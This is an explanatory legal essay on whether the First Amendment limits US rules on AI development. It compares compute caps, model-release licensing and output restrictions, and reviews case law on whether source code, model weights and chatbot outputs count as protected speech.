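# The First Amendment and limits on AI development: compute and hardware caps compared with rules on model outputs

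## The kinds of rule at issue and how free-speech cases are decided

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech", and the Supreme Court has long held state and local governments to the same limit. Companies as well as citizens can invoke the amendment. Companies have often done so successfully against laws on films, video games and social media, and AI developers have begun to invoke it too. A legislature that wants to slow or restrict AI development therefore has to consider first which kinds of rule the amendment applies to. A limit on how many chips a company may own and a limit on what a chatbot may say could both serve to keep a dangerous capability from becoming available, but a court would treat them very differently.

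Much depends on which stage of a model's development or use the law regulates. To build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a developer uses many thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. During a training run, which can last for months, these chips adjust billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. The resulting numbers are the model weights, which a computer uses to turn an input into an output. The developer may publish the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, or keep them private and let customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (an API). The public sees the model's outputs, meaning the text, images or code it returns, only after the developer has made it available in one of these ways.

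A legislature can step in at any of these stages. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the lawsuits that American AI regulation might provoke, consider licences for training, for the release of weights and for API access. Other proposals go after hardware or outputs. Four simplified rules cover the main choices:

- Rule A (compute cap): nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 operations or hold more than a set number of advanced chips.
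- Rule B (approved-model list): no model above the compute threshold may be released unless an agency has tested it and put it on a list.
- Rule C (subject rule): no model may give instructions for making biological weapons.
- Rule D (viewpoint rule): no model may produce text that promotes a named political opinion.

Rule A applies to the chips and the training run, before there is anything to read. Rule B applies at release, and Rules C and D apply to outputs. Real bills seldom fit these categories neatly, and one kind of rule can act as another. For example, an agency that runs the list in Rule B might refuse a model because it explains how to culture a pathogen, which would give the list the same effect as Rule C.

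### The order of the court's questions

A court hearing a free-speech challenge usually starts by asking whether the government is acting at all, because the First Amendment restricts only governments. If a developer trains its model to refuse questions about nerve agents, a user has no constitutional complaint. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a dispute over Florida and Texas laws on social media, the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice to remove posts from its main feed as the platform's own protected expression. The constitutional problem was the state's attempt to stop the removals. Rules A to D are all statutes, so each clearly involves government action. The question is harder when officials pressure a company in private, which lawyers call jawboning. Courts treat that pressure as government action once it amounts to coercion.

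The next question is coverage, or whether an activity counts as speech under the First Amendment at all. Burning a flag in protest counts, but dropping one into a fire by accident does not, to use an example from Mark and Scher. The Supreme Court extended coverage to video games in 2011, reasoning that they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music. Lawyers disagree about whether a model's code, weights and outputs qualify, and the answer may differ for each.

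If a court finds that the First Amendment covers what a law regulates, the government must justify the law under one of the stricter tests described below, which the law may still pass. Some speech has no First Amendment protection, including extortion, bribery, criminal solicitation and false advertising. The Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2024) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that such speech gains no protection when a machine produces it. Where a law touches no covered speech, or only unprotected speech, the court applies rational-basis review, which requires a legitimate aim and a rational connection between the law and that aim. Courts review limits on truck drivers' hours this way, for example, and laws of that sort rarely fail.

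If the law does burden protected speech, the court asks whether it is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A city's ban on all political posters in a park is content-based. A ban on posters that criticise the mayor is worse because it is viewpoint-based, favouring one opinion over another. A ban on posters taller than two metres is content-neutral because it applies regardless of subject or message and the city can justify it on other grounds, such as keeping paths clear.

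Sunstein applies these categories to AI with little change. A law forbidding AI to discuss foreign policy would be content-based, and a law forbidding it to criticise the president would be viewpoint-based, but he lists a flat ban on certain kinds of AI, or a pause, as content-neutral. The computer scientist Jeremy Straub takes a much broader view of what counts as content, arguing in The Regulatory Review's *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?* that most limits on AI use are content-based. He relies on a 1972 sentence in which the Court said government has no power to restrict expression because of "its content". Sunstein quotes the same sentence and calls it overstated and ambiguous. Straub is also writing about limits on using AI, for instance at state universities, and his argument is much weaker against a compute cap, which applies whatever the model would have written.

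A rule's classification determines which test courts apply. Most content-based rules face strict scrutiny, which requires a rule to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A statute against discussing fishing online, one of Sunstein's examples, would certainly fail. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court said that strict scrutiny works only if it is "almost always fatal in fact". Viewpoint-based rules are even less likely to survive, and Sunstein calls the prohibition on them close to irrebuttable.

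Content-neutral rules face intermediate scrutiny. The rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A ban on noisy parades at night would probably pass. The government need not show that it chose the least restrictive method available. For rules on the time, place or manner of speech, courts also require that speakers have other good ways to get their message out. Sunstein expects that a law allowing people to use AI only between 9:00 and 9:15 in the evening would fail the test. Even under this milder test, a law can fail because of the legislature's stated reason for it. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court thought that Texas's social media law would fail because the state's declared aim was to correct the mix of opinions on the platforms, which is itself related to suppressing expression.

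Many laws reduce speech while aiming at something else, and the lost speech is called an incidental burden. For example, a fire marshal who closes an unsafe theatre also stops the play. The Texas statute in *Free Speech Coalition*, which required pornographic websites to check that visitors were adults, is a less obvious case, and it shows how much the choice of test can affect the outcome. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, reasoning that filtering software on children's devices would restrict less speech. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and let the law stand. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law by six votes to three, finding that Texas was regulating children's access to material they had no right to see and that the burden on adults was incidental to that.

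Three courts thus applied three different tests to the same few pages of statute. The law on incidental burdens is not fully settled. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, the Supreme Court has reviewed laws that mainly regulate non-expressive conduct sometimes under intermediate scrutiny and sometimes under a standard close to rational-basis review.

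That uncertainty matters most for Rule A. Mark and Scher state in passing that the First Amendment does not cover the hardware behind a model, and that the status of software is unclear. Chips are not speech, but neither are paper and ink, and at a Capitol Hill briefing held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the internet trade association NetChoice, pointed out that a tax on a newspaper's ink and paper violates the First Amendment. He did not add that the tax the Supreme Court struck down in 1983 singled out the press, and that newspapers pay general business taxes like everyone else. A compute cap could resemble either kind of tax, depending on whom it reaches and why the legislature passed it.

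A rule or order that forbids speech before it occurs, or requires permission first, is a prior restraint. The standard example is a court order that stops a newspaper from printing a story, which judges presume is invalid. They are more tolerant of permit systems, such as a city's system for parades, if the procedure guards against abuse. Mark and Scher put government secrecy orders for AI research in the same class as the newspaper order. They compare a licence to release a model to a parade permit, and they expect courts to accept it if the procedure is sound. Rule B would raise this issue only if the First Amendment covers releasing a model.

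The table gives the likely starting point for each rule, on the assumption that a court finds coverage.

| Rule | Stage at which it acts | Type at first sight | Test that would probably follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, compute cap | Chips and training run | Content-neutral, with an incidental burden on speech | Intermediate scrutiny, or something close to rational-basis review |
| B, approved-model list | Release | Neutral threshold, but possibly a prior restraint | Depends on the agency's criteria and procedure |
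| C, subject rule | Outputs | Content-based | Strict scrutiny, unless the instructions are unprotected speech |
| D, viewpoint rule | Outputs | Viewpoint-based | Strict scrutiny, with almost no chance of passing |

### Who can sue, and over how much of the law

A lawsuit needs a plaintiff whose own rights are at stake. An AI system does not qualify because, as Sunstein argues, it has no First Amendment rights, just as a toaster has none. The people involved with the system are better placed to sue.

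The developer can argue that building a model involves expressive choices. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, bases this claim on *Moody* and points to the choice of training data, the behaviour that a company trains its model towards, and the limits it sets on answers. The user who prompts a model for a campaign leaflet is a speaker using a new tool. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, holds that AI output deserves protection because it is a joint effort of the user and the company, as Shyla Lensing (2026) reports in *Silicon Speech*, an account of a debate at Vanderbilt Law School.

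Readers can claim a right to receive information, and this right can exist even where the speaker has none. In 1972 the Supreme Court accepted that American professors had a First Amendment interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist who had been refused a visa, although he had no such right himself. The professors still lost, for reasons specific to immigration, so the case better supports the existence of the interest than its strength. Sunstein relies on it when he calls a ban on AI criticism of the president plainly unconstitutional. Yet he also lists as unanswered the question of whether the First Amendment protects people who want to read something from an AI. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the second, more cautious one better describes the case law.

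These complaints are more concrete under some rules than others. Rule D stops a user from getting a particular opinion from an existing model. Under Rule A, a reader would be complaining about being denied text from a model that nobody has built, while the developer could at least point to a planned training run that it had to cancel.

A plaintiff must also decide how much of the law to attack. *Online speech showdown*, a note on *Moody* by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that an as-applied challenge contests one application of a statute, while a facial challenge seeks to invalidate the whole statute. To win a facial challenge under the First Amendment, the plaintiff must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial in number compared with its legitimate ones. The Supreme Court acknowledged in *Moody* that it has made facial challenges hard to win. It sent both cases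 back because the lower courts had focused on products like Facebook's News Feed and had not worked out whether the laws also covered other services, such as direct messaging. The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) reads the decision as requiring courts to analyse the full scope of a law's applications in every facial First Amendment challenge.

This is a serious obstacle for a challenger to Rule A. A limit on advanced chips would also apply to buyers who want them for weather simulation or oil exploration, and a limit on training compute could apply to models that produce no text for the public. Most of the rule's applications have little to do with speech, and a court would have to weigh them against the ones that do. A university laboratory with one planned model might do better with an as-applied challenge. The government could not defend Rule D in the same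 way, because every application of it suppresses an opinion.

A developer can also lose an early request to block a law for reasons that have little to do with free speech, such as waiting too long to sue. In July 2026 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that generate nude images of real people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The company argued that the law was content-based and restricted too much speech. According to AI Challenge Watch's litigation tracker entry *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused to suspend the law mainly because xAI had waited three months after it passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that Minnesota can enforce the law while the case continues. xAI has filed a notice of appeal.

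### What the Supreme Court has left open

As of early December 2026, no Supreme Court decision settles how this doctrine applies to the training, weights or outputs of AI models. The usual starting point is the 2011 video-game decision, in which the Court said that the basic principles of free speech do not vary when a new medium appears. Calvert (2026), in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, sees the opinion as a safeguard against lawmakers who would relax those principles for new technologies. The Court repeated its 2011 statement in *Moody*, but the Justices may not regard AI as just another medium. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*, a newsletter commentary on the *Moody* opinions, notes that almost every Justice expressed doubt about whether using AI tools to curate posts is protected speech. Those remarks were early,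 and the case did not require the Court to resolve the question.

Lower courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects AI outputs. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, reports that the first court to face the question said in 2025 that it was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech, and that the case then settled. Lyons thinks many chatbot outputs are protected. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence in a suit by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has told the federal court that the amendment does not shield the company's conduct.

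Scholars are just as divided. At the Vanderbilt debate that Lensing describes, Alexander Tsesis of Florida State University's law school replied to Volokh that language models lack consciousness, intention and human reasoning, and that legislatures should therefore have real latitude to require human oversight of them. That debate and the pending lawsuits against OpenAI and Minnesota all concern model outputs, not caps on chips or training compute.

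## Whether code and model weights count as speech

The closest precedents for restrictions on building or publishing a model concern ordinary computer code. Between 1999 and 2001, three federal appeals courts considered whether the First Amendment covers software. In 2026, a fourth interpreted that coverage more narrowly. Lawyers who disagree about model weights mostly argue from these cases.

A programmer writes source code in a language such as C or Python, which other programmers can read. A computer cannot run C directly, so a program called a compiler translates it into object code, a string of ones and zeros that the processor executes. AI developers also write source code, including training code, which controls how the weights are adjusted, and inference code, which uses the finished weights to answer a prompt.

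A model's weights are numbers set by training, not written by a person. If a programmer wrote a program to switch on a fan above 30 degrees, the source code would include the number 30, and anyone who knew the language could find it. A small neural network trained to do the same job would contain numbers such as 0.83 and −1.27, with no line stating the rule. Like object code, weights are hard for people to read, but most object code is compiled from source code that a person wrote.

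### The encryption cases

In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software because encryption helps foreign targets hide their messages from American intelligence. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and two short programs in C, and later in English instructions that followed the programs line by line. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of them. Under the rules that an appeals court later reviewed, posting encryption code on the open internet counted as exporting it.

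On appeal, in *Daniel J. Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges struck down the licensing scheme as a prior restraint. They first held that source code is expression when cryptographers use it to convey their ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating what the code could make a computer do, not the ideas it expressed. The majority answered that source code does nothing until someone compiles it, and that under the government's theory "one drop" of function would remove all protection.

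Bernstein's facts were unusually favorable to his claim that code is speech. Snuffle took up fewer than four printed pages, and the version he submitted could not encrypt anything because it lacked the necessary hash function. He wrote it partly to protest rules that controlled encryption but not hash functions, by showing how easily one could turn a hash function into an encryption system. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought these facts were atypical. He wrote that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it and very few want to read it. He would still have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work.

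The majority in *Bernstein* wrote that much software is surely not expressive, though people often reduce the decision to the slogan "code is speech". In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code, since Snuffle involved none and nobody had submitted evidence about object code's expressive uses. Mark and Scher misread the decision on this point, which matters more for AI than the slogan does. They write that the court determined that object code is not protected expression, because it communicates with a machine and not with people, and they compare weights to it. That comparison may be a good one, but *Bernstein* does not show that object code or weights fall outside the First Amendment.

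The opinion is not binding. Less than five months after issuing it, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the appeal before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, in an order published as *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999). The larger panel never ruled. Other courts have cited the opinion's reasoning ever since.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same export rules. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials told him that four of his five programs fell under the controls. They also said he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but would need a licence to export it in electronic form if it included controlled software.

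The trial court ruled against Junger, reasoning that the function of source code overshadows its expressive side. The Sixth Circuit reversed in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley* (2000). The judges observed that programmers communicate with source code as musicians do with scores, even though most people cannot read a score. They held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an expressive means of exchanging ideas about programming. They said courts should consider what the code can do when examining the government's reasons for regulating it. They added that national security can outweigh the interest in speech, but did not decide whether it did here, because the government had just amended the rules. They sent the case back to the trial court.

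### Code that gives orders to a machine

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, paid more attention to whom code addresses. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the defendants sold software that generated buy and sell signals for currency futures, and they urged customers to follow the signals mechanically. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect this use of the software, which was meant to work "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient" (quoted in Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), a filing in a later case about gun files). The court distinguished this use from distributing software to convey information or opinions.

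The Second Circuit decided *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* in 2001. Film studios encrypt DVDs, and in 1999 a Norwegian teenager and two people he had met online wrote DeCSS, a program that undid the encryption and let users copy films to a hard drive. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted an article about DeCSS on his website and attached its source code and object code. He said that readers expected to see the evidence, and that leaving the code out would be like writing about a picture without printing it. Eight studios sued him under a 1998 copyright statute that bans trafficking in tools for breaking such protections.

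The judges reasoned that protection for code depends on whom the programmer is addressing. The First Amendment never protects commands to a computer. It may protect what a program communicates to an ordinary user, depending on whether the program engages the user's mind, and a mere mouse click does not count. It does protect code that one programmer shows another. The court included object code because some people can read it, though with great difficulty.

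Corley nonetheless lost. The Second Circuit found the ban content-neutral because it applied to DeCSS for the program's ability to make a computer decrypt a disc. That capability is not speech, even if a reader could also learn something from the code. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban. This may be the most useful holding in the older cases for AI regulation, because it lets a government concede that code is speech and still restrict it for what it does.

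### The Third Circuit's decision on gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making guns with a 3D printer, including a working single-shot plastic pistol that has no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company to stop publishing the files for the state's residents. That November the legislature made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey, other than a registered or licensed gun manufacturer, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or a gun part. The company and a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, sued. After years of dispute over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled against them on February 12, 2026.

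In *Defense Distributed*, the three judges agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that a court may not assume it covers the code in a given case, because code is "inherently functional". Purely functional code "with no actual or intended expressive use" gets no coverage. The person claiming coverage must show that the particular use of code the law burdens communicates ideas.

The judges explicitly rejected *Junger*. They reasoned that a musical score has no purely functional use, whereas code can make something happen that expresses nothing. They borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who had observed in 2000 that robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach someone how to rob one. That does not make robbery speech, and the judges made the same point about computer viruses and ransomware.

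Defense Distributed also argued that its files were protected simply because they were information. The court disagreed, comparing the files to aeronautical charts. Such charts convey information, but other judges have likened them to a compass, a product people rely on rather than a work they think about.

In place of *Junger*'s rule, the Third Circuit listed five things for courts to examine:

- the technical nature of the code, for instance whether it is source code or object code
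- how people use it in context
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- what purpose it serves
- what it communicates, if anything

The plaintiffs lost because their complaint lacked detail. It listed file formats and asserted that every file had scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", but it did not explain which files the statute reached or what ideas those files conveyed. The trial judge had offered the plaintiffs a chance to add more, but they declined. The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether a printable gun file is speech, and a fuller complaint might have survived.

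Commentators have read the decision in opposite ways. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the decision had improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, since the court accepted that code can qualify as speech. *Is Code Protected Speech?*, an article in the Richmond Journal of Law and Technology, treats the test as a new obstacle. The obstacle seems larger than the benefit, at least for anyone who had relied on *Junger*. According to Defense Distributed, a federal judge in Florida adopted the five factors two weeks after the decision and denied temporary relief to another plaintiff who had not supplied enough facts.

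In August 2026 the company asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (No. 26-184) and decide whether New Jersey's courts were entitled to keep the lawsuit and whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". On the second question, the company argues that the Third Circuit has split from the Sixth and broken a consensus that the federal appeals court in Washington described as recently as 2022.

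The two courts do conflict, but more narrowly than the company suggests. Junger wrote his programs to teach students, and the Third Circuit would probably have found that use expressive too. The courts would be more likely to disagree about source code that someone posts without explanation.

New Jersey at first waived its right to respond to the petition in *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The docket shows that the Supreme Court requested a response on September 24 and that the state filed one on November 25. It shows no ruling on the petition. The Court ordinarily requests a response before taking a case, so the request suggests that at least one Justice was interested, but the Court denies most petitions even after requesting a response. If it takes the case, it could review only the dispute over location and leave the law on code unchanged.

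### How the tests apply to weights

The Sixth Circuit relied on separate premises in *Junger*, and not all of them apply to weights. One is that the First Amendment covers a medium people use to exchange ideas, even if most of the public cannot read it. Another is that a medium remains covered when it also performs a function. Both would help someone who wants to publish weights, since neither the obscurity of the numbers nor their use in running a machine would count against coverage.

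The factual premise that programmers use source code to communicate is hard to extend to model weights. An engineer who wants to understand a colleague's model reads the paper and the training code, and perhaps tries the model out, because she would learn almost nothing from reading the weights.

A defender of First Amendment coverage could answer that having the weights is still the best way to learn about the model. Kerr's criticism of *Junger* targeted this kind of argument. He wrote that the best way to explain a padlock is to hand someone a padlock to take apart. If that were enough for coverage, every object would be speech about itself. *Junger* protects weights only on this very loose reading, and the Sixth Circuit's holding was limited to source code.

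*Corley* is slightly more promising for treating weights as speech, because the court held that the First Amendment covers object code, which hardly anyone reads. But the court relied on the fact that object code can convey information a person can understand. A judge applying *Corley* to weights would have to decide whether a researcher who needs other software to find any meaning in the numbers is reading them.

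Under the Third Circuit's test, the same file could count as speech for one publisher but not for another, because the court looks at the particular use that a law burdens. The table shows how the five factors apply to a company that supplies weights for customers to run and to a university group that publishes the same weights alongside a study.

| Factor | Company supplying customers | University group publishing a study |
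|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Lists of numbers that people cannot read unaided | The same |
| Use in context | Customers load the weights into inference software | Other researchers probe, alter and compare them |
| Sender and recipient | Company to customers' machines | Researchers to researchers |
| Purpose | To run the model | To let others check a finding |
| What it communicates | Little, apart from what the model later writes | Evidence for the study's claims |

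The company would probably lose. The university group could at least plead the facts that Defense Distributed left out, but it might still lose, because the Third Circuit also said that a mere capacity to communicate does not turn conduct into speech.

### The dispute over weights

Rozenshtein (2024) makes the fullest argument against First Amendment coverage of weights in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He compares the source code of a toy model with a list of weights, and observes that anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, while even a skilled engineer could not say what the numbers mean. In his view, people use weights to instruct a machine, not to express ideas to one another. He also cites a draft by the legal scholar Doni Bloomfield that analyzes the question.

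Trevino and Nikolich (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Securing the Weights* and describe sharing weights as conduct. Mark and Scher agree, but they expect the First Amendment to cover training and inference algorithms, which engineers write, discuss and teach in graduate courses.

This argument rests partly on whether people can read weights and partly on what they mostly do with them. The first point is stronger. The second closely resembles Judge Nelson's dissent in *Bernstein*, and the majority rejected that view because the evidence showed that cryptographers did use code to express ideas. The Third Circuit is more sympathetic to arguments about what code does, but even it examines the use that the law burdens, so a researcher's claim would not fail just because many other people had downloaded the same file to run a chatbot.

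Rozenshtein anticipates the objection that weights are scientific data, because the raw output of a seismograph is unreadable too and weights are in a sense a highly compressed version of the text that a model learned from. He replies that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe the world. This reply again relies on the most common use, so it is stronger against an ordinary distributor's claim than against a scientist's.

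The argument that the First Amendment covers code and model weights starts from the encryption cases. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, represented Bernstein in one of them. In 2026, it responded to export controls on two Claude models by arguing that "code is still speech" and that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns as the old limits on encryption. In 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and a number of academics had warned the Commerce Department that controls on publishing weights could hinder scientific dialogue.

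The history supports EFF only in part. The winning arguments in the 1990s depended on people being able to read source code, and EFF does not explain how those arguments would extend to model weights, which are numbers that nobody can read. EFF's better argument is that people need software to express themselves, so a government that takes away the software also restricts the expression.

Rozenshtein accepts a version of this. He writes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though the game's object code is not itself protected. Similarly, a restriction on weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model.

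He considers the problem small in practice because most people use models through the cloud and never need the weights. That is a fair answer when a law restricts only the publication of weights, but it does not work for Rule B, the approved-model list, which would also keep an unlisted model out of apps and off the cloud.

Supporters of coverage can also point out that a language model's function is to produce language. Mark and Scher raise this objection to their own position. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans are partly expressive and partly structural, and concede that the two are harder to separate in a language model. They answer that the numbers inside the model are still instructions to a machine, which seems right for the weights themselves.

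*Corley* is harder to apply to some laws on model weights, however. DeCSS unlocked discs, so a law aimed at its function had nothing to do with any message. A law against weights that can generate instructions for making a biological weapon also targets a function, but that function is producing text on a particular subject. A court might treat such a law as content-based, like Rule C, if it regards the outputs as speech.

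### Training code, papers, books and interpretability

The case for First Amendment coverage of training code is strong when a developer publishes the code for others to read. *Junger* protects it almost automatically, and under the Third Circuit's test the developer could point to human readers and an intention to explain something. The case is weaker for code that a company never shows to outsiders.

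Under *Corley*, a command to a computer is never protected speech, so a developer could have a right to publish a training program but not to run it. This distinction favours Rule A, the compute cap, which would limit only how much computation people could perform with training code, not their freedom to write and share it. To challenge the cap on speech grounds, the developer would have to find expression elsewhere, for example in its choice of training data.

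The First Amendment fully covers a research paper. Even in Bernstein's case, the State Department conceded in 1995 that its rules did not restrict his paper. Attaching model weights to a paper makes them look more like evidence and less like a product, which would help under the Third Circuit's test but does not guarantee that the authors could publish them. Corley attached DeCSS to a news article and gave a sensible journalistic reason, and the court still ordered him to take the code down. If a law restricted weights because of what a computer can do with them, the authors might have the right to publish only the paper.

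Printing a model's weights in a book would test how much the medium matters. The encryption rules exempted printed code, although the government reserved the right to control printouts that were easy to scan. A reader could study a printout of Snuffle in an afternoon. At a thousand numbers per page, a model with 70 billion weights would fill 70 million pages, and readers would learn little from them. Under the Third Circuit's reasoning, such a book would resemble an aeronautical chart more than a treatise.

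A publisher could still print a few volumes as a protest against AI regulation, as people once did with encryption code. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would apply to such a protest, but he expects the government to win if the restriction passes what amounts to intermediate scrutiny.

Interpretability research poses the hardest problem for opponents of coverage, because researchers use software to study weights and try to work out what the numbers inside a model do. Mark and Scher note that the field still largely does not understand how models work internally, which supports the claim that weights are illegible today. But if constitutional coverage depends on legibility, it could change as the research improves.

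The researchers' published findings are plainly speech, but their access to the weights is less clearly protected, because a right to publish results does not usually include a right to obtain the thing studied. For example, a virologist may write about a dangerous virus but has no free-speech right to receive a sample of it.

The claim that weights are speech is strongest when someone shares them to communicate a finding. Suppose a researcher changes a few thousand numbers in a model, finds that it no longer lies about a certain subject, and sends the altered copy as proof to a fellow scientist, who learns something by examining the change. A judge who followed Kerr might still treat the copy as a functional object, like a padlock, rather than as speech. A judge who disagreed could protect that exchange through an as-applied ruling and leave the law in force against companies that distribute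 weights for customers to run.

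## Whether a model's outputs count as speech

A chatbot's essay looks much more like speech than the weights that produced it, because someone can read it and agree or take offence. But anyone challenging a law on outputs must still show whose freedom of speech it restricts: the model's, the developer's, or that of a user who speaks through the model or reads its outputs. A court could accept one of these claims and reject the others.

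### The model

Few lawyers now argue that a model has rights of its own. The law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton made the best-known case for such rights in 2016. They reasoned that free speech exists to serve democratic debate, the search for truth and personal autonomy, and that a sufficiently advanced program could contribute to all three. They concluded that existing doctrine would present few barriers to protecting such a program as a speaker.

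The fullest reply is *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, by Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston. He disputes the unstated premise that anyone whose speech has this kind of value also has First Amendment rights. He points out that Belgians take part in democratic debate and seek the truth, yet the Belgian Marxist in the 1972 visa case had no such rights. Animals have none either, and in 1983 a federal appeals court refused to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of a talking cat named Blackie because a cat is not a person.

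*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that the First Amendment covers AI-generated content and that it doesn't matter whether the speaker is human, since the Court has long protected corporations. But as Salib notes, the Court based corporate speech rights on the rights of the citizens who make up a company, and no citizens make up a model. Even Volokh, Lemley and Henderson's *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), which favours broad protection, accepts that AI programs have no constitutional rights. Sunstein compares AI to a toaster but lists whether AI itself has constitutional rights as an unanswered question. He too relies on the rights of human speakers and readers.

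### The developer

In his March 2026 paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold makes the developer's claim in three steps:

1. The First Amendment protects editorial control, meaning a speaker's choice of what to include in a newspaper, a parade or a social media feed.
2. A developer exercises the same kind of control when it shapes a model's training and limits its answers.
3. A law that dictates a model's outputs overrides those choices.

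He concludes that such a law restricts the developer's own expression.

*Moody* supports the first premise, because the Supreme Court treated selecting and arranging other people's posts as expression. But the majority did not address feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online. In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) infers from this limit that AI systems, which mainly respond to prompts, may have weaker protection when they work more like tools than speakers.

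Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a further doubt in a concurrence that no other Justice joined. She reasoned that if a platform writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a particular position, the algorithm simply carries out a human choice. She then imagined owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave a language model to decide which posts are hateful. She left open whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice in that case.

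Barthold treats Barrett's remarks as a proposed rule that a human must make an expressive choice about each output, and calls that rule wrong and unworkable. This reads too much into a question. Barrett was also discussing a model that sorts posts written by people. A chatbot developer has a weaker First Amendment claim than the platform in her example in one respect, because no human wrote the text at issue. But some developers write detailed principles for a model's answers, which may strengthen their claim, while the platform's owners in her example gave a single vague instruction.

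At least one lower court has since distinguished between kinds of curation. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose ruled that the First Amendment protects a platform when it blocks speech but not when it recommends it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticises the decision. By the same logic, a chatbot developer would have a stronger First Amendment claim for its model's refusals than for its answers.

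Salib objects to the second premise. He contrasts a chatbot with *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player works as a border officer for a totalitarian state. The game's designer built it to convey a message, whereas the makers of GPT-4 wanted a system that could produce almost any text. GPT-4 can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, for example, a subject on which its engineers probably had no message.

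Salib argues that training a model to have good values does not make its outputs the developer's speech. If a mother teaches her child to be kind and the child then says "I love Aunt Jennifer," those words are the child's, and the mother may dislike Jennifer. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison add in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) that developers disown what their models write. Google, for example, states on a help page that Gemini's suggestions do not represent Google's views. A company that tells its users this will find it awkward to argue in court that the outputs express its views.

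The objection works well for rootworms but less well for refusals. If a company trains its model not to argue for any political candidate, each refusal applies a policy the company chose, much as removing a post does. At the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy briefing, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive, but she rejected the idea that everything is speech or that nothing is.

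### The user as a speaker

Volokh and colleagues find the developer's claim hard to settle and put more weight on users. They first argue that the First Amendment protects technologies that help people speak, from the printing press to the internet, and that generative AI is one of them, since people use it to draft text, fill gaps in an article or research a subject before writing about it. They conclude that the First Amendment protects AI programs as tools for creating users' speech. In their closest precedents, appeals courts protected people filming the police, who could show others the footage even though the camera itself expressed nothing.

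Sunstein went further in a 2023 draft that Salib quotes, calling AI the person's instrument and saying it is irrelevant that AI generated the text. Salib rejects the premise that the output is the user's own expression. Suppose Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty writes one that mentions cream, which the traditional recipe doesn't include. The mistake is Betty's, and Amber speaks only if she then recites the poem. Salib argues that a user likewise speaks when she adopts a model's text, and that a law on what the model may generate does not stop her from adopting what she receives.

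One of Sunstein's examples fits this account. A man called Jones asks ChatGPT for a libellous statement about his neighbour and posts the result. Sunstein would treat Jones like a journalist who repeats another journalist's story, so his liability would depend partly on whether he knew the statement was false. Jones repeats someone else's words and becomes responsible by posting them.

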